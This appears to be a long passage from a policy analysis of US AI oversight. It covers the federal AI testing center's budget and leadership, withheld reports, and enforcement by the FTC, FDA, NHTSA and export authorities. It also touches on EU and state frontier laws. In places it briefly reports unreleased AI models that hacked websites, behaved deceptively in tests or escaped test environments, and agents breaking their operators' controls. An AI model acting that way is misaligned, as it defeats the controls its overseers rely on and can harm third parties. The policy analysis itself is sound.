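The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 suggest that legal power would not be enough either. The Commerce Department, which houses the center, had the power to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The center appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic shut it off, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

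Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the center influences developers. When companies release a model, they usually publish a document describing how they and others tested it. Transformer notes that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have reported some privately. The British institute's larger budget and staff are a likelier explanation for the difference than regulatory powers, which neither body has.

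### Three names and no permanent director

The center began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's AI order of October 2023. NIST (2024) described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and dealing with the risks of advanced systems. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and late that year it and the British institute published joint tests of American models.

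The Trump administration kept the institute rather than closing it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to give more attention to national security and foreign competitors. Its NIST page now says it should focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has to compare American AI with that of rival countries and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It got its third name in the fall of 2026, after President Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

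The center's work has changed less than its name. Axios had reported that the center was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it continued to test models and signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website that month without explanation, according to Transformer.

After the hacking incidents of mid-2026, the center worked with two security agencies on the risk that AI systems will escape human control. The phrase "demonstrable risks" might seem to exclude this risk, which was once largely theoretical. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. It recommends ten voluntary practices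 for developers, such as assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, being able to shut them down quickly, and notifying the government of incidents. If Congress ever requires companies to report control incidents, it will need a similar definition of them.

The center's leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Fall took over but resigned after about three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

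Scientific integrity policy has little bearing on this. It protects findings and the people who report them but does not guarantee anyone the director's job. A president is also entitled to want a director he trusts. But the people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for the few companies that build them, and fewer of them will apply if they can lose the post within a week for having worked at the wrong one. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to argue the center's case to the Treasury or the NSA.

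### The budget

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that the loan adds about $5 million a year, for a total of about $15 million.

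News reports disagree about the gap with Britain mainly because some count the loan and others don't. The Associated Press says the center has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That figure uses only the $10 million appropriation and implies that Britain spends about $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the center, which uses the $15 million total, including the loan, and implies that Britain spends just under $90 million. The second year of the loan ended on September 30, 2026, so the larger gap is now more accurate unless other money has replaced the loan.

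IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contractors. The British institute has more than three times the American center's staff.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. This is a poor target, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. A better method, which IFP also uses, is to add up the cost of the center's tasks. IFP estimates that a basic version of the center would need $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything assigned to it in the AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The largest item is about $25 million to develop tests and standards.

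Others have proposed both more and less ambitious plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the most expensive one. It calls for 80 to 150 technical staff, who would also advise the president in an emergency, and a computing facility that foreign governments could not break into. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a facility holding the best American models would be an obvious target for spies. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than companies use for training, so much of the cost would be for security.

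| Proposal | Yearly budget | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | The present work and a little more |
| IFP, basic version | $26 million | Core tests and standards |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones |
| Just Security | $60 million | Regular testing, including of Chinese models |
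| FAS | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up | Secure computing, research and emergency advice |
| IFP, full version | $84 million | Everything in the AI Action Plan |
| Representative Obernolte | About $100 million | Extra duties that Congress expects to add |

The $20 million in the first proposal would not cover FAS's smallest team of 80 people, which would cost $28 million at IFP's rate.

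#### The AI Security and Innovation Act

This bill, which Jay Obernolte sponsored separately from the broader Great American AI Act, would put the center into law, so a president could no longer abolish it alone. It would also give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

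Obernolte called the amount "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because he did not yet know the right numbers. Transformer reports that a House rule capped the authorization at $20 million.

The bill also orders a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some members of the committee have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security experience, or to the Department of War or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business will conflict with testing for danger. Moving the center would not remove that conflict entirely, because every department answers to the same president. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

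#### Who is responsible for the shortage

Hardly anyone in Washington argues in public that the center has enough money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that testing experts could easily earn more at a company, and that he wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million. The president's budget request, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, would have nearly tripled the center's appropriation.

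Congress has not been hostile to NIST either. It rejected deep cuts for fiscal 2026 and gave the agency $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI (2026)). The center's $10 million was less than 1% of NIST's total.

The administration could also have moved money to the center without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion research account. Increasing the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that discretionary money. It would come from other laboratories that have already lost many staff, so NIST's leaders might reasonably refuse. Still, the shortage of money is largely a matter of priorities. Congress or the administration could end it within a year or two, although finding the people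 to spend the money well would take longer.

### Findings that the public did not see

If weaker scientific integrity policies are making it easier to hold back findings about AI, the effect should appear first at the testing center and NIST. They have held back or delayed several documents since late 2024, but the best-known case happened while the stronger rules were still in force.

#### The red-teaming report

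In the fall of 2024, NIST took part in an exercise, known as red-teaming, in which outside researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. Over two days they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to an August 2025 Wired story. One participant wrote in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the resulting report never came out, and pointedly added that this was in January 2025.

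The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes Wired's account. Several people familiar with the study told Wired that NIST withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for this kind of exercise, so the fear of a clash may have been partly mistaken.

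The Gold Standard Science order can't have caused this, because President Trump signed it four months later. NIST's 2024 policy, which prohibited censorship and unreasonable delay, was still in force. If Wired's sources are right, officials suppressed the report without being told to, because of what they expected a new president to think. An integrity policy is poorly suited to preventing that, because there is no improper order for a scientist to complain about.

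#### Two slower documents

In November 2024 NIST approved a draft study by the economist Julia Lane on how to measure whether AI standards work. NIST had not published the study by June 2025, when she released it elsewhere. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) notes the approval but gives no reason for the delay. NIST published a report with the same purpose in 2026. The delay began under one administration and continued under the next, and may have been ordinary bureaucracy.

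The other delay involved the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The former State Department official writing in Just Security, who led American diplomacy on AI, saw the center test the model within a week of its January 2025 release. The Commerce Department's leaders then held the results for months because they could not decide what to do with them. CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that September, finding that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security.

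This case has the most plausible connection to integrity policy. The department's new policy, which the Trump administration had paused, might have given the center's scientists a way to complain about the delay. But indecision is a more likely explanation for the delay than suppression, because the findings made Chinese AI look bad and the administration would have had little reason to suppress them. The episode also shows that the center could produce a result quickly and lacked only permission to release it.

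#### The halt of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center could still test models and share the results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's report.

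The reported reason was concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The concern is legitimate, but the center can publish useful results without giving attackers instructions, as it did for GLM-5.2. There was probably also a struggle over responsibilities. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

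On June 26, the North Carolina Republican Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's new role and did not dispute the security concerns. He argued that published tests help American researchers and companies, and that the center's reports on Chinese models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

The halt was either narrower than the first reports suggested or temporary. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 less than six weeks after the Journal's story, and its study of Kimi K3 a week after that. The news list on the center's NIST page also includes a later Z.ai model, the October guidance on control incidents and a November notice about draft guidance. The Associated Press's report in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad.

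The list includes no assessment devoted to an American model since the halt, but it doesn't seem to include one from the preceding year and a half either. The last were the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. American models have since appeared mainly as comparisons, and they still do. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives scores for Mythos Preview. So the halt may have ended less than its critics feared. It could still have mattered a great deal, because it came just as Mythos and GPT-5.6 made an independent public assessment of an American model especially valuable.

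Weaker integrity rules do not explain the halt very well. At least one of the officials who ordered it worked in the White House, where NIST's policies don't apply. The 2024 policy would have given scientists a better way to complain and a clearer right to discuss unclassified findings with reporters, so they might have made the halt more embarrassing. They could not have used it to overrule the national cyber director, and they would have found a security reason hard to challenge under any version of the rules.

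#### Publication by a partner

A company now publishes some of the center's work. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center under a research agreement from February 2025. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions.

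The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. They often recognized that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This evidence is useful for writing rules on chemical weapons.

But relying on a partner has drawbacks. Scale sells testing to companies and governments, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. A company can also choose what to publish based on its own interests. The chemistry results may still be right, but an agency that wanted to base a rule on them would have to check them itself.

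The center is also trying to improve how others test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. An agency could use such a method to decide whether a model helps beginners make weapons. The comment period is 90 days, longer than the 60 the government recommends for binding rules, though the finished guide will be voluntary.

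### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center were asked in the fall of 2026 to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center. The informal reporting, together with the plan to move three senior officials there, would put the center's work much closer to the president.

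Critics worry that this will make the findings less independent. People who report to the president's staff may hesitate to write that an American company's new model is dangerous. An informal arrangement is also harder to oversee, because there may be no record if a White House official asks for a change to a finding. The new arrangement could make the weakening of the integrity rules matter more, although the weakening did not cause the arrangement.

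The opposite reading is that the center has been independent but ignored, as it was over Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Closer ties could get its evidence to decision-makers and perhaps bring in more money. FAS, which wants a much stronger center, has itself proposed that the director become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes assessments of the leading American models.

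FAS, however, would write the adviser's role into a statute, and the British institute had a public record and a large budget to protect its reputation. The American center has an acting director, no statute of its own and a budget that depends on Congress every year. If its staff disagreed with the White House about an American model, they would have few ways to make that known. All three model assessments on its news list since the halt are of Chinese models, so the public has not yet seen what happens when an American company or the president dislikes a finding.

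## Enforcing existing laws against AI companies

The testing center cannot force a company to do anything, but other agencies can, using laws that Congress wrote for older problems. The four that have done the most with AI are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. If the loss of staff and expertise had badly weakened federal enforcement, these agencies should have brought fewer and weaker cases since 2025.

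The effect of a staff cut depends partly on who has to act first.

| Agency | Main law | When it usually acts | Who has to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | After a suspected violation | The agency |
| FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Before a device goes on sale | The company |
| NHTSA | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | After cars are on the road | Mostly the agency |
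| Bureau of Industry and Security | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Before an export, or after an illegal one | The company for a license, the agency for a penalty |

Companies that need an agency's permission suffer when it has too few reviewers, and they will probably complain to Congress. But when an agency has to find problems itself, it finds fewer if it is short of investigators, and the companies concerned have no reason to complain.

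### Unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC can act against any practice that is deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Both tests apply regardless of the technology involved, so they cover chatbots. In 2023 the agency used the unfairness test to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can get an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

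The FTC had about 1,300 employees in late 2024. In May 2025 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he wanted to cut that to about 1,100. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the agency to review earlier investigations and orders for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Ferguson had voted against the order in 2024, objecting that the tool also had honest uses and that the agency had not shown that anyone had posted a fake review. His objection was reasonable, and the FTC continued to pursue companies that made false claims about AI. In April 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the agency put its accuracy on ordinary writing at 53%.

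The agency then opened a much larger investigation. It began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On September 30, an official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The news came a day after AI companies signed the accord on self-policing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

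On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

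This is good evidence against a simple decline. Even while shrinking, the agency has demanded more from frontier developers than it did under President Biden, when it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in 2023. The subpoenas also let the government legally compel companies to respond, a power it lost with the 2023 reporting requirements and doesn't have when the testing center makes a request.

But a subpoena does not always lead to charges. The 2023 investigation had produced none by the time Biden left office. To judge the answers, the FTC needs people who can tell an inadequate safeguard from a good one that failed, and it has few of them. The request for marketing materials suggests that it may concentrate on deception, which is easier to prove. If a company told customers that its agents could not leave a test environment, but its own records show that they could, the agency would need little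 expertise in AI safety to prove deception.

### AI in medical devices

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. Under a 2022 law, the maker can also ask the agency to approve a plan for later changes to the software, and then make those changes without applying again. An AI law could include a similar option, since developers change their models often.

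In February 2025 the administration dismissed hundreds of probationary FDA employees, including reviewers of AI devices. The device industry objected, partly because companies pay fees meant to fund timely reviews, and within days the agency asked many of the reviewers to return. In March the health department announced about 3,500 further job cuts at the FDA but said the cuts would spare reviewers. Other staff, such as those who write policy and answer companies' questions, had less protection.

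The reviews continued, and the agency's public list of authorized AI devices grew from about 1,000 at the start of 2025 to more than 1,200 by July. Most of them were for reading medical images. Some of the added devices had been authorized before the cuts, and the count doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked them. The evidence for such devices was often thin well before 2025. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that 43% of 521 authorized AI devices had no published clinical validation data.

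The larger change has been in what the FDA chooses to review. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from FDA regulation, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. In January 2026, the agency interpreted this exemption more broadly in new guidance. For example, it no longer planned to regulate certain programs merely because they gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several. The administration argues that review delays useful products and that a doctor still makes the decision. Critics worry that busy doctors accept what the software tells them. The new guidance was a policy choice that a fully staffed FDA could also have made.

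### Automated driving

NHTSA can write safety standards, but it doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. The agency can order a recall if it later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, including a defect in software. No federal standard yet sets out how well an automated driving system must drive, so the agency relies mainly on its power to act on defects.

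The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has a source of information with no equivalent for frontier models. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. In 2025 the agency loosened the order, and companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if its only serious consequence was that the car needed towing. The Transportation Department presented this as part of a plan to remove unnecessary burdens and stay ahead of China. The department also made it easier for American companies to get exemptions from standards that assume a human driver, such as rules on mirrors and pedals.

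NHTSA has lost a larger share of its staff than most agencies. Reuters reported in 2025 that the agency would shrink by more than a quarter, from 772 employees to 555. The first dismissals, in February 2025, fell heavily on a small office for vehicle automation. Elon Musk was then leading the administration's cost-cutting, while NHTSA was investigating his company Tesla. The agency responded that its staff had grown by about 30% under Biden.

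The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still opened large investigations. In October 2025 it began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software. The same month it began investigating Waymo, whose driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. So a weakened agency could still get a company to fix an AI system without new legislation.

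But these cases were fairly easy to detect, because anyone can film a taxi passing a school bus. A subtler fault, such as reacting slightly too late in fog, might show up only in a careful analysis of crash data. Losing engineers would do the most damage to the detection of these subtler faults, and outsiders would be least likely to notice that damage. The agency was also slow before the cuts. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's defect investigators regularly missed their own deadlines.

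### Export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides who needs a license to export sensitive technology. It used this power against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but its work on AI mainly concerns the chips used to train and run models.

In March 2025 the administration withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had given the bureau. Democratic senators said this was 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and her Democratic counterpart objected that the law did not let the administration accept only part of the emergency money. Congress then gave the bureau about $235 million for fiscal 2026, over a fifth more than before.

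The bureau's policy has been harder to follow. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce Biden's last-minute export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal it. This created doubt about whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies had used operations in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's best chips without licenses. On May 31, 2026 the bureau told exporters that they did need a license, which it could easily have made clear a year earlier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that this requirement had been in force since November 2023.

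Some of the changes in between were deliberate. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau began deciding case by case whether to license sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming it would refuse. Sellers had to meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Supporters of such sales argue that they earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

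#### The rule on remote use

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in another country. A new rule that addresses such rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

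The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centers linked to work as a unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Anyone already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a license.

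The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for AI model weights.

A rule this detailed shows that the administration can still make binding rules. But it governs who may use American chips and puts no safety duties on model developers. Its origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau supplied the legal authority, but the policy and drafting apparently came from other parts of the government.

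In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that some former Commerce officials allege the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. If they are right, the department had both the information and the legal authority to act.

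#### Penalties and licenses

The bureau has punished violations more severely. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training for exporters has slowed as penalties have risen, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that the department is engaging less with industry. One large penalty can take fewer people than answering thousands of questions, so an agency short of staff might well shift toward penalties and away from guidance. A president who wanted to look tough could also choose this approach.

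Companies notice a shortage first in licensing. Many American companies report long delays in getting licenses to sell to China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82% of the affected firms in a US-China Business Council survey said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell more to China, but the complaint has had some effect in Congress. In June 2026, senators from both parties proposed reforming the bureau and giving it technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

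### Courts and unclear statutes

An agency that applies an old law to AI will often have to argue about what the law means. Under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to decide for themselves what the statute means.

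Supporters of the decision argue that interpreting laws is a judge's job. They add that under *Chevron* a law's meaning could change with every new president, which made it hard for companies to plan. The decision also restrains an administration that wants to read its duties narrowly.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge may still give weight to an agency's interpretation if it is thorough, consistent and based on technical knowledge. Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them, and Congress can still expressly leave a question to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would do this by requiring an official to set minimum requirements for safety plans. A rule under that act would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that relied on a broad reading of a consumer law from 1914.

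Suppose the FTC accused a developer of an unfair practice because its unreleased model had escaped from a test and hacked a website. The judge would first have to decide whether the FTC Act covers this. The law is about injury to consumers, and the owner of the website never bought anything from the developer. Before 2024, a reasonable argument from the FTC might have been enough. Now the FTC would have to persuade the judge that its interpretation is the best one. A detailed study of how such attacks end up harming ordinary people would help.

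If the FTC won that argument, it would still have to prove the injury and show that the benefits of the developer's conduct did not outweigh it. The developer would say that stronger isolation would have slowed its research and might not have stopped the model. To answer, the agency would need evidence on how burdensome better safeguards are and how often they work. Limited scientific evidence would therefore weaken the FTC's case on both the meaning of the law and the facts.

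The bureau's rule on remote use is in a stronger position. Commerce had said for years that using software over the internet was not an export. The new rule mostly avoids that problem because it regulates the transfer of chips and treats remote use as a reason to require a license. Morrison Foerster still considers some of the rule's assertions about past arrangements open to dispute. Export law is also exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, on which *Loper Bright* rests, so a company would have fewer grounds to challenge the rule.

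Agencies rarely have to defend inaction in this way. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a decision not to enforce a law. The bureau could therefore stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement, and the FDA could decline to enforce requirements for some software by issuing guidance. An agency usually needs a proper record to repeal a rule, but not to stop enforcing it. Because agencies need evidence mainly when they enforce the law strictly, a loss of scientific capacity will tend to reduce enforcement even if nobody intends it to.

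### The president's power to fire commissioners

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. It usually has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to fire commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter's dismissal letter instead described her service as inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

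The Supreme Court ruled for the president on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Court found that the FTC exercises this power because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

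The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing officials and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. They also saw no principled reason for the Court to treat the Federal Reserve differently, which it did in another decision the same day. The majority's position has the same democratic appeal as the administration's argument for control over career staff.

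The ruling matters more when the evidence in a case is weak or disputed. Commissioners of any party will probably agree if a company's records prove that it lied. When the evidence is thin, they have to use their judgment, and a commissioner who can be fired at any time has a reason to judge as the president would. Minority commissioners can also publish objections to the evidence, as Ferguson did in the Rytr case in 2024. The agency later adopted his objection, but when it set the order aside, no commissioner from the other party was left to publish one.

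This could lead to too much enforcement as well as too little. Anthropic, which has been in a long dispute with the administration, warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate scrutiny. It also said the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Curi thinks the agency's focus on the company appears to confirm the warning. The subpoena to OpenAI is evidence against that reading, and the recent hacking incidents gave the FTC good reason to investigate both companies. But Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agency is acting on the evidence or on the White House's wishes. Too little enforcement would be harder to correct than too much, because a judge could throw out a weak case but hardly anyone could compel the FTC to bring a strong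 one against a favored company.

The decision also limits what Congress can do about AI. In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to license advanced models. Congress could still create one, but it probably could no longer protect the members from dismissal if they wrote rules or took companies to court. The Congressional Research Service suggests other safeguards, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Either would slow the regulator down, a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim not to exercise executive power, although the Court did not define the limits of that power.

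### Europe's AI Office

The European Union has the kind of AI law that the United States lacks, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, test their models, order a model's withdrawal and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

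The AI Office has nevertheless struggled to hire experts. It had about 125 employees in 2025, and many worked on research funding and industrial policy instead of the safety of advanced models. When the rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August, the office still had no lead scientific adviser, a post it had advertised the year before. Like NIST, the Commission turned to outside contractors for skills it was short of, offering about €9 million for help with evaluating dangerous abilities.

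In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. They also find that agents make it harder to tell whether the EU's AI Office or national authorities are responsible for enforcing the AI Act. For general-purpose models, the act relies heavily on a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers can comply. European lawmakers have postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

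The Gold Standard Science order, Schedule Policy/Career and the American buyouts cannot have caused any of this. The common cause is that AI companies pay far more than governments do. The Commission makes the problem worse by recruiting slowly and generally hiring only citizens of member countries. So a good part of the American shortage of AI specialists would probably exist under any president.

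Britain's better-funded AI Security Institute shows that a government can overcome much of this disadvantage. It pays unusually high salaries for the public sector and gives researchers early access to leading models.

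## What the states can do without federal help

States can regulate AI without federal approval unless a federal law preempts theirs, and Congress has not passed a general law that does. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 in 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Many of these laws cover particular uses, such as deepfakes in elections. Only a few address how companies develop frontier models, the area federal law covers least.

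### The frontier laws of California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in September 2024 and asked a group of academics how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would check what they said. State Senator Scott Wiener then expanded a bill, SB 53, along these lines, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

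New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | More than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report serious incidents | Much the same |
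| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under both laws, a developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. Neither law requires a model to pass a test before release.

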